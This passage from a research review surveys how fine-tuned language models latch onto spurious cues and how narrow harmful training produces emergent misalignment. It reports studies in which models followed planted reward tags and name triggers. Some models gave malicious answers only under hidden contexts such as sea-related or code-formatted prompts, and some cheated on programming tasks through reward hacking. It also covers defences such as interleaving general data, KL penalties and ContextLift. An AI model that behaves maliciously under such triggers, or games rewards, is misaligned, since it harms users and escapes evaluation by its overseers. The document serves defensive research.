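When the high tag was moved to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of commonsense questions. Models fine-tuned on the same questions without tags chose it on only 12–16%. A tag with the nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well. The models fine-tuned with tags still answered 72–78% of questions correctly when there were no tags, so an ordinary test would have given little sign of the problem.

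In other runs, the tag was right only some of the time, while the training answers stayed correct. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the results were:

| How often the tag was right in training | Misleading tags followed | Accuracy without tags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 86.0% |

The model almost ignored a tag that was right half the time, even though such a tag is informative when there are four options. Jia and Wu tested more levels of tag accuracy on maths questions, where the rate of following the tag rose most steeply when the tag was right about 86–94% of the time. That range is slightly above the models' own accuracy on these questions, which was 81–87% after training with a tag that was right half the time.

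A simple calculation gives a similar threshold. Suppose the tag is right with probability *p*, the model's own answer is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the tag is more likely to be right if *p* is greater than *q*. So the exceptions only have to make the cue less reliable than the model's own answer. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the cue would need to be wrong in just over 10% of the examples that contain it. Jia and Wu suggest another explanation, that following the tag is a simpler rule and therefore easier to learn, but they did not measure how simple it is.

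Instructing the models to ignore the tag was no substitute for training on examples where the tag did not predict the answer. Giving the instruction after training had almost no effect. Adding it to every training example didn't help either, because the tag still predicted every answer, so training never penalised the models for following the tag.

The experiments above used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Jia and Wu also tried *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The setting *β* controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its original behaviour. When the tag was misleading, the tagged option got the highest score on 99.0% of questions after supervised fine-tuning, 80.9% after DPO with *β* = 0.05, and 61.9% after DPO with *β* = 0.1.

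This doesn't show that DPO is safer, because DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and the model with *β* = 0.1 also favoured option A when there was no tag. These figures come from the scores of the option letters because the DPO models did not reach a final answer within the short output limit.

### Adding examples without the cue

Developers might instead dilute the cue by adding examples that don't contain it. Jia and Wu tested this with training sets of 6,000 commonsense questions, of which only a small share had tags. The tag was always right when it appeared. The table gives accuracy when the tag was on a wrong option:

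| Share of training questions with tags | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5% | 66.8% |
| 1% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| 2% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 10.4% |

At the 1% setting, only 61 training questions had tags, but accuracy with a misleading tag was already below 50%. Accuracy without tags was between 81% and 88% in all the mixtures with tags. (The results come from one training run per setting, and the 0% models had a larger test set.)

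The added questions reduced the share of data with the cue, but included no cases where the cue was wrong. The tag's presence therefore worked like a dataset marker, and the model could follow the tag when it appeared and solve the question otherwise. By the calculation above, adding 61 questions with the tag on a random option should be more effective. With five options, the tag would then be right in only 60% of tagged questions, well below the models' own accuracy. So few exceptions might not be enough in practice, though, and Jia and Wu did not test this.

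General instruction data didn't remove the reliance either. With Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, in place of the untagged questions, Qwen3 followed the misleading tag on 65.3% of questions when 1% of the data was tagged and 86.0% when 5% was. But a model trained only on Alpaca followed it on 59.7%, far more than one trained on untagged commonsense questions. Qwen3 may have tended to follow such tags before fine-tuning, and training on untagged questions may have suppressed that tendency while training on general instructions did not.

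### When clean examples strengthen the association

Adding clean examples sometimes strengthens a cue's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was an obsolete bird name. When they then asked the model general questions with Michael in the prompt, it answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time.

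With 20,000 added requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9% but stayed low for other names. A similar experiment used lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. Training on 5,000 such lists never made a new model answer in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists for other users made it answer Michael in German 72.0% of the time. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

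Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has one feature for the task and one for the name. In the original data the two always occur together, so either could account for the trait. A penalty on large weights favours the task, which is assumed to be the larger feature and so needs a smaller weight. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not produce the trait, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that appears on unrelated prompts with the name is

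*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of original and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The penalty acts like *a* extra examples against using the task and *c* against using the name. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 original examples, *L* is 3% with no clean data. With *q* = 1, it rises to 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

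If the added data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3% however much is added. This matches the results for birds and German, where general instruction data alone did not create the effect. Data closer to the narrow task may therefore not always be safer to add. Similar examples can break a correlation if they contain the cue, but they may teach the model that the cue matters if they lack it.

Removing the names from both kinds of example eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing datasets, developers could remove or standardise templates and tags that identify an example's source, but they have not tested this on real training data.

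Removing a cue from the data may not stop a model from responding to it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies words that prompt a model to reason step by step because many worked solutions in its training data begin with them. Changing "Alright" to "Duck" in the training data of the model Olmo made "Duck" work almost as well, but "Alright" stayed effective. When the researchers also gave "Alright" a conflicting use, by putting it before one-letter answers in a set of flashcards, it became worse than no cue.

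### Varied contexts and the last layer

Exceptions can also come from showing the same fact in many contexts. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested this in *Facts in Stats* by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on artificial sequences. Each sequence follows one of ten templates and contains one of 100 facts, each a pair of tokens. The templates differ in the statistical pattern of the surrounding tokens, in where the fact appears, or in both.

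The level of diversity is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At 10%, each fact appears in only one template. The model sees each fact and each template about equally often at every level, so only the number of combinations of fact and template changes.

With low diversity, models recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates but often failed in new ones, and longer training did not help. But when facts appeared in the same position in every template, models could reliably use that position to find them, and low diversity delayed learning only slightly. After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with intermediate diversity did best, and those trained with high diversity needed more time to catch up.

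Behnia and colleagues then tried last-layer retraining, which had worked well on Waterbirds. They froze all but the last layer of a model trained at 10% diversity and retrained that layer on data with 90% diversity. Recall in new templates barely improved. When they instead froze the features of a model trained at 90% diversity and trained a last layer on the 10% data, recall in new templates was perfect. Performance fell when they let the rest of that model train on the 10% data too.

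On Waterbirds, the network could already recognise the birds, but here training on uniform data had not produced features that separated the fact from its template, so no reweighting could recover the fact. To restore recall, Behnia and colleagues had to copy a high-diversity model's last layer along with either its token embeddings or its attention patterns, which control how the model combines information from different positions.

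Last-layer retraining is therefore a reasonable choice when the model already has the core feature and developers have some balanced data. A language model fine-tuned after broad pretraining is more likely to have the core feature than these small models were. If the model lacks it, developers have to train the earlier layers on the varied data as well.

### When no exceptions are available

Sometimes developers can't get examples that break the correlation, or can't recognise the unwanted behaviour well enough to write them. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, propose a method (CAFT) that changes the model's internal activity during training instead of the data. It appeared at ICML in 2026 and has three steps:

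1. Find directions in the model's internal representations that might correspond to the unwanted concept. One way is to look for the main differences in activity before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Another is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to split the activity into many simpler features.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and choose the directions to remove.
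3. Fine-tune the original model again with those directions removed. For a direction *v* of length 1, this replaces each representation *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*, which has no component along *v*.

Training can't reduce the error by using a concept that isn't there, so the model has to fit the data another way. After training, developers can run the model without removing anything.

In one test, a gender-bias task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically. Gender and profession were correlated in every training example, and the test set reversed the correlation. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the wrong rule. In a second task, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to answer one while ignoring the other. Across these tasks, CAFT raised accuracy on the reversed test from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. An earlier workshop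 version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues), reports that CAFT completely removed the spurious correlation in the gender task and succeeded in 12 of 16 versions of the second task.

CAFT depends on finding the right directions, which takes a lot of manual work. It failed when the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because kh4dien and colleagues could not find directions that separated such similar concepts. The model may also learn the shortcut despite the removal, or learn a different one that nobody has looked for. The researchers present CAFT as an option for when more data isn't available, not as a replacement for adding examples.

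Removing a concept can also remove information that the task needs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* therefore proposes GRASP, which only prevents new reliance on a concept. GRASP first fine-tunes the model as usual to find the strongest direction of change in each adapted layer. It then starts again from the original model and subtracts that direction from every update.

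GRASP needs no label for the unwanted trait, but it assumes that all the examples share the trait, that the trait dominates the change, and that the task itself varies. In a test on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, GRASP more than halved the model's rightward drift on unrelated political topics and also improved its financial advice. By design, it leaves in place any reliance on spurious cues that the model had before fine-tuning.

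Developers who can't retrain a model can change its inputs instead. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with different values of the shortcut, then take a weighted average of the original model's predictions. The results approached those of models fine-tuned on balanced data. The method requires knowing the shortcut and being able to change it without changing the right answer.

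Software could delete a tag like "(Reward: 5)" before the question reaches the model. That would work fairly well for Jia and Wu's commonsense questions, but not for their maths questions. After training with a perfectly reliable tag, the models' accuracy on maths questions without tags was only 32–41%.

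## General data mixed in against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow data can change how a model answers unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. According to Dubiński and colleagues, about 20% of the model's answers to questions on other subjects were then harmful. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*.

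### How far it resembles a spurious correlation

The insecure-code examples fit two rules equally well, "write insecure code" and "be malicious". A dataset where every cow stands on grass has the same kind of ambiguity. Testing on more coding requests would not distinguish the two rules, but asking for a dinner recipe might. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites one explanation for why models learn the broad rule, which is that it is more stable than the narrow one and takes a smaller change to the weights.

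The comparison with Waterbirds is loose. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is part of the input, but no coding request contains malice. The ambiguity here is about how broadly the model should apply a way of answering. This makes general data more useful than in Waterbirds, because a harmless answer to an ordinary question directly contradicts the rule "be malicious".

Emergent misalignment could also be partly forgetting, if fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Results from Kaczér and colleagues suggest that forgetting plays only a small part. Up to 26% of a model's answers to general questions were harmful after they fine-tuned it on harmful answers, compared with at most 1.3% after they fine-tuned it on harmless answers to the same kinds of request.

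### Interleaving general data

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 harmful examples from one of four domains: insecure code, or bad legal, medical or security advice. They also added ordinary requests with helpful answers from the public dataset WildGuardMix, spread evenly through the training run, a method they call *interleaving*. The number of added examples ranged from 1% to 50% of the number of harmful ones, so ordinary data made up at most one third of the mix.

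They asked each model the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, each in three formats. Another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

Kaczér and colleagues also wanted the model to keep giving harmful answers in the domain it was trained on. This tests whether the defence lets a model learn from the customer's data, and is the counterpart of in-distribution accuracy.

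Random general data reduced misalignment sharply but had a side effect. The table averages the results over the four domains. The selected examples are those chosen by the method described below.

| General data added | Misaligned, random examples | Incoherent, random examples | Misaligned, selected examples | Incoherent, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
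| 1% | 10.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 11.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 26.4% | 0.2% | 13.4% |

Adding 270 random examples (5%) removed almost 90% of the misalignment. With 20%, however, nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, but there were too few to explain the fall in misalignment.

### Choosing which examples to add

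The selection method looks for answers that an aligned model finds likely and a misaligned one finds unlikely:

1. Fine-tune several models on harmful data from domains other than the one to be defended.
2. For each general example, compute the average loss per token of its answer under the original model, *L*_aligned, and under the misaligned models, *L*_mis.
3. Score the example by (*L*_mis − *L*_aligned) / (*L*_aligned + *ε*), where *ε* is a small constant that stops a very low *L*_aligned from inflating the score.
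4. Discard answers that contain "sorry", "cannot" or similar words among their first ten, then add the highest-scoring examples that remain.

An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones would score about 0.5. Training on it should push the model away from the malicious rule, because that rule predicts the answer badly.

The last step removes refusals. Misaligned models often comply with harmful requests, so refusals have a large loss gap and take up many of the top places in the ranking. Kaczér and colleagues added the filter because training on so many refusals made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. The filter had an even larger effect on misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. When 5% selected data was mixed in, 11.3% of that model's answers were misaligned with refusals included and 4.5% without them. With random data, 5.2% were misaligned,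 so selection without the filter was worse than random choice. With 50% filtered data, the figure fell to 0.3%.

Selection may preserve coherence because the score favours answers with a low loss under the original model, which are close to what that model would have written. Coherence also did not deteriorate as Kaczér and colleagues added more random WildGuardMix requests with answers written by the original model.

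### Penalising change instead

The main alternative is a *KL penalty*, which some of the replay experiments also used to limit changes in a model's predictions. For two sets of next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, the KL divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. Training then minimises

loss on the narrow set + *λ* × KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models

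where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the narrow set itself, which requires no extra data.

They also tried three other methods. One penalises changes in the model's internal representations. Another adds a direction associated with evil behaviour, a *persona vector*, to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves. *Inoculation prompting* puts an instruction to be evil before every training example, which gives the model an explanation for the harmful answers other than its own character. The table again averages the four domains, with 5% of general data for each kind of interleaving:

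| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty (*λ* = 0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on representations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random general data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected general data, no refusals | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
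| Random requests, model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

The KL penalty and the persona vector gave the most coherent models, but unlike interleaving, both interfered with learning the narrow task. Weakening the KL penalty to *λ* = 0.03 let the model trained on bad legal advice learn most of its narrow task, but 18.4% of its general answers were still misaligned. On the narrow set, the penalty discourages both the harmful legal advice and the malicious rule, so it cannot block the rule while allowing the advice.

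The same problem appeared with harmless tasks that require unusual answers. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task that swaps the meanings of the operators, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. On the version that swaps plus and times, accuracy reached 30% with ordinary fine-tuning and 36% with selected data interleaved, but stayed at zero with the KL penalty. The penalty slightly improved the score on reading questions in Faroese, so how much it hurts accuracy seems to depend on how far the right answers are from those the original model would give.

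Interleaving also did no harm when a smaller Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with or without 5% general data, while a strong persona vector reduced accuracy to 38%.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences between methods could be noise. The drop from 18.8% to about 2% is far too large to be noise, and it appeared in every domain.

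### Why other researchers found mixing insufficient

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, July 2025) had reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared seven methods in two settings, each with only a small amount of *alignment data*, the paper's term for examples of good behaviour.

The first setting was emergent misalignment from bad medical advice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give harmful answers to medical questions while staying aligned elsewhere. Their alignment data was about 300 conversations with a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Simply adding these conversations to the training set made general alignment slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the alignment data gave a better trade-off between the two.

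The second setting was closer to an ordinary spurious correlation. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the data fitted both "confirm right answers" and "agree with the user". The model got better at mathematics but became more likely to confirm false claims, including claims about medicine and capital cities, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly.

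Here the alignment data showed an assistant correcting users about capital cities. Mixing it in did not reliably stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers to divisor problems, and only corrections of divisor problems did. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions or representations was more promising, as was removing the part of each training update that conflicts with the alignment data. The results varied a lot across six training runs, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

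The two studies appear to disagree about both mixing and KL penalties, though the disagreement about KL penalties is mostly one of terminology. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the narrow set, where the model is supposed to change, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it to general conversations, where the model is supposed to stay the same. A penalty on general conversations leaves the model free to learn the narrow task, as it did in the replay experiments of Marek and colleagues and Shi and colleagues.

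The disagreement about mixing is harder to explain. It can't be only a matter of quantity, since 5% of Kaczér and colleagues' narrow set is 270 examples, slightly fewer than Azarbal and colleagues used. Several other differences probably contributed:

- **Quality of the added answers.** In a reply to a reader, Azarbal and colleagues explain that their conversations came from a dataset of preferences, in which the preferred answer is sometimes only the less bad of two. A more varied safety dataset worked better.
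- **Who wrote the answers.** The original model had not written them. Ordinary training on them teaches the dataset's own habits, while a KL penalty on the same conversations only asks the model to keep its original predictions.
- **The definition of misalignment.** Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 for alignment as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues drew the line at 30. A mediocre answer would fail the first test and pass the second.
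- **The domain.** Medical advice was also the hardest case for Kaczér and colleagues. With 5% of random data, it left 4.4% of answers misaligned in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one, the highest figures of the four domains. In slides from November 2025, Soligo (2025) likewise reports that mixing bad medical advice with good advice on many other subjects did not keep the misalignment narrow.

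The standard test also contributes to the disagreement. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigated the conflicting results on the same two Qwen models and found that no single property of the added data explained them. Much of the difference came from the length of the test prompts, since the usual questions are short and longer prompts gave substantially different rates of misalignment. The paper also identified a region of the model's internal activity that predicts whether a set of general data will work. Rewriting the data to fall in that region made it more effective.

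Differences in answer length in the training data can also distort results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, largely because the aligned and misaligned answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch back and forth between the two behaviours.

A small experiment by Azarbal and colleagues suggests why the choice of general data matters. They taught Gemma to assign colours to points on a map based on an accompanying word from one of several categories, such as foods, animals and emotions. They then fine-tuned it only on positive emotions, with the colours swapped, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

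Adding 20 examples that used a single food word restored the right colours for that word but hardly at all for other foods. With five words from one category, the improvement began to spread to other categories. Negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to the words in the narrow set, were the last to recover and recovered the least. General data therefore helped least on inputs just outside the narrow task, and none of the standard questions about emergent misalignment are that close to the task.

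### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested prompts near the boundary in April 2026, and their results are the main objection to mixing. They use the term *conditional misalignment* for harmful behaviour that appears only on prompts resembling the narrow fine-tuning set.

In one experiment, the general data had the same form as the harmful data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, and all other dishes were safe. The poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The models were then asked the standard questions, along with versions related to fish or the sea.

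With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Neither question asks for a recipe, so the model had learned malicious behaviour broader than poisoning fish dishes, and a mention of the sea could trigger it. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

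The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with everyday requests answered by GPT-4.1, so the harmful and general data looked completely different. They then asked the model the standard questions, which were unrelated to code, with and without a system prompt that told it to put its answer inside a Python string.

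| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |

With a mix fraction of 10%, GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers in the code-like format. Raising the fraction to 80% lowered the misalignment rate in that format by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 95%.

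This is roughly what the two-feature classifier predicts for a visible dataset marker, since the general data changes the rule only for inputs that look like general data. Here the marker is anything that suggests code. Presenting the question as part of a web application or saying the user is a Python programmer also raised the rate. The sharp division between the two kinds of prompt resembles how chest X-ray models used the hospital as a cue.

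The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models or to code. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved the same way after training on insecure code. When the training data mixed bad security advice with general data, a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which is common in real use, was enough to bring out misaligned answers.

Some questions did not follow the average trend in misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o a single wish, misalignment in the code-like format peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose further. They checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap. Other questions showed no misalignment until the share of insecure code passed some threshold. Adding general data could therefore increase misalignment on a particular question, even though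 it lowers average misalignment.

### Fine-tuning on general data afterwards

Developers could also try to repair a misaligned model by training it on general data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 everyday conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was about 0.1% or lower on standard questions. In the code-like format it was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o, and most of those misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

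This is much less than the 22.3% that remained after mixing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model that had forgotten its narrow training would show the same improvement. Forgetting would defeat the purpose of fine-tuning for a customer who wants to keep a narrow skill. But if the harmful examples got into the data by accident, the developer has no reason to preserve what the model learned from them.

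Results from a more realistic training process are less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues cite research at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

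### What mixing still achieves

Dubiński and colleagues say that mixing often eliminates misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduces it on prompts that contain a trigger. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, the misalignment rates were 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked coding. With mixing, the rates were below 0.4% and about 22–25%, respectively. The coding prompts may not have been identical, so the second comparison is approximate. A model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances will do less harm than one that misbehaves everywhere, provided its developers know about those circumstances.

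Misalignment that remains after mixing may go unnoticed. To detect it, an evaluation has to ask about unrelated subjects in prompts that share features with the narrow dataset, such as a mention of its subject, its format or its system prompt. It also has to ask the same questions without those features, and compare the answers with the original model's, to show that the misalignment depends on both the feature and the fine-tuning. Results for individual questions are worth reporting because an average can hide a question on which the model got worse. If the model will act as an agent, the evaluation should include agent tasks as well as chat.

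This requires knowing which training examples were harmful, and developers who knew that would usually remove them. For developers who don't know, Dubiński and colleagues suggest searching for triggers automatically with a tool such as Murray and colleagues' SURF. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a test prompt is from the training prompts in the original model's internal representations. This distance helps to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer will be, so developers could start the search with the prompts closest to their own fine-tuning data.

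Some triggers would be hard to guess by any method. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting by training models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking. More generally, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) describes how models often tie a behaviour to incidental patterns in the training data, so a defence can seem to work only because the test prompts lack those patterns.

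### Adding harmless answers in the harmful context

Mai and Kaczér, two of the researchers who had proposed interleaving, accept the objection in *ContextLift* (October 2026) and treat conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a mixture of bad security advice and general data, every prompt that describes a security problem has a harmful answer, and every other prompt has a harmless one. More general data can't break this correlation, because it contains no security problems with harmless answers.

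Their method builds such examples from data the developer already has:

1. From each prompt in the narrow set, take the opening sentences that describe the user's situation, stopping before the first request. A simple text-matching rule does this by looking for question marks and phrases such as "can you".
2. Choose general examples equal to 10% of the narrow set, and make one copy of each.
3. Attach one of the extracted descriptions to the request in each copy, and leave the harmless answer as it was.
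4. Train on the narrow set, the general examples and the copies together.

A copy might describe an office network problem and then ask for a cake recipe, and the answer would be an ordinary cake recipe. The method takes descriptions from the whole narrow set, so it doesn't require labels or knowledge of which examples are harmful.

Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the earlier harmful datasets. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned when a sentence about the user's situation in that domain came before a standard question. Each of the two defences added data totalling 20% of the narrow set.

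| Added to the narrow set | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General data | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| General data, half of it as plain duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| General data, half with everyday descriptions | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| General data, half with descriptions from the narrow set | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without the extra sentence, general data alone left only 1.9% to 5.6% of answers misaligned. The second row therefore confirms the objection for the kind of model and data that Kaczér and colleagues used. Mai and Kaczér chose their general examples at random, apart from removing refusals, so they did not test whether selection by loss gap would help. Such selection seems unlikely to help, because the selected examples also lack the harmful context.

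The full method removed most of the remaining misalignment without reducing performance on the narrow task. On held-out questions from the trained domain, 93–99% of answers were still harmful, the same as with general data alone. On four harmless tasks, including the Faroese questions and the altered algebra, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning. When harmful examples were only a tenth of the narrow set, the method reduced misalignment from 7.5–18.3% with general data alone to 2.0–4.1%.

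Everyday descriptions, taken from ordinary conversations, surprisingly achieved about three quarters of the improvement without any reference to law, medicine or security. The model may learn from the copies, in part, to respond to the request and give less weight to whatever comes before it. Descriptions from the narrow set add direct evidence that the harmful context can have a harmless answer.

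These results fit the planted-cue experiments by Clarke and colleagues and by Jia and Wu, in which adding examples without the cue failed to remove its effect. Mai and Kaczér's copies, by contrast, contain the cue and contradict it.

The evidence so far comes from one fairly small model and one amount of added data. The method can only break correlations with text that it copies, so it would miss a trigger in the system prompt or the output format. It also does nothing for prompts that go straight to the request. Mai and Kaczér could not properly test it on insecure code, because that dataset produced little misalignment in their model, so it is unknown whether the method would stop the code-like format from triggering misalignment in GPT-4o. The copied descriptions may also contain customers' personal details.

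*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests a different kind of added data, in which the model reports on itself. In GPT-4.1, interleaving these self-reports reduced emergent misalignment more than interleaving harmless data did. Combining the self-reports with inoculation prompting also reduced the spread of misalignment to system prompts related in meaning to the one used in training.

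### When the narrow data is harmless

A related problem can arise without any harmful examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on answers that were appropriate in their context but would be wrong in others. The answers in one dataset encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, and those in another recommended choosing farm animals by sex.

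The models carried these habits into settings where they were inappropriate. After training on the research data, 12–31% of answers to questions about users' privacy were misaligned, compared with at most 2.4% before. After training on animal breeding, 29–51% of answers to questions about gender equality were misaligned, compared with at most 3.4% before. Broader tests of alignment showed little change, so the standard questions would not have revealed the problem.

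General safety data did not reliably help with the privacy problem, even when there was four times as much of it as narrow data, but adding appropriate answers to privacy questions did. As in the divisor problems, the added examples had to come from the area where the model went wrong.

This is harder for developers to prevent than the misalignment in Mai and Kaczér's experiments, where the narrow set contained the context that triggered the harmful answers. A program could copy that context without anyone having to identify it first. A dataset about sharing research data, however, contains no descriptions of apps and their users for a program to copy. Bakman and colleagues knew which examples to add because they had designed the problem.
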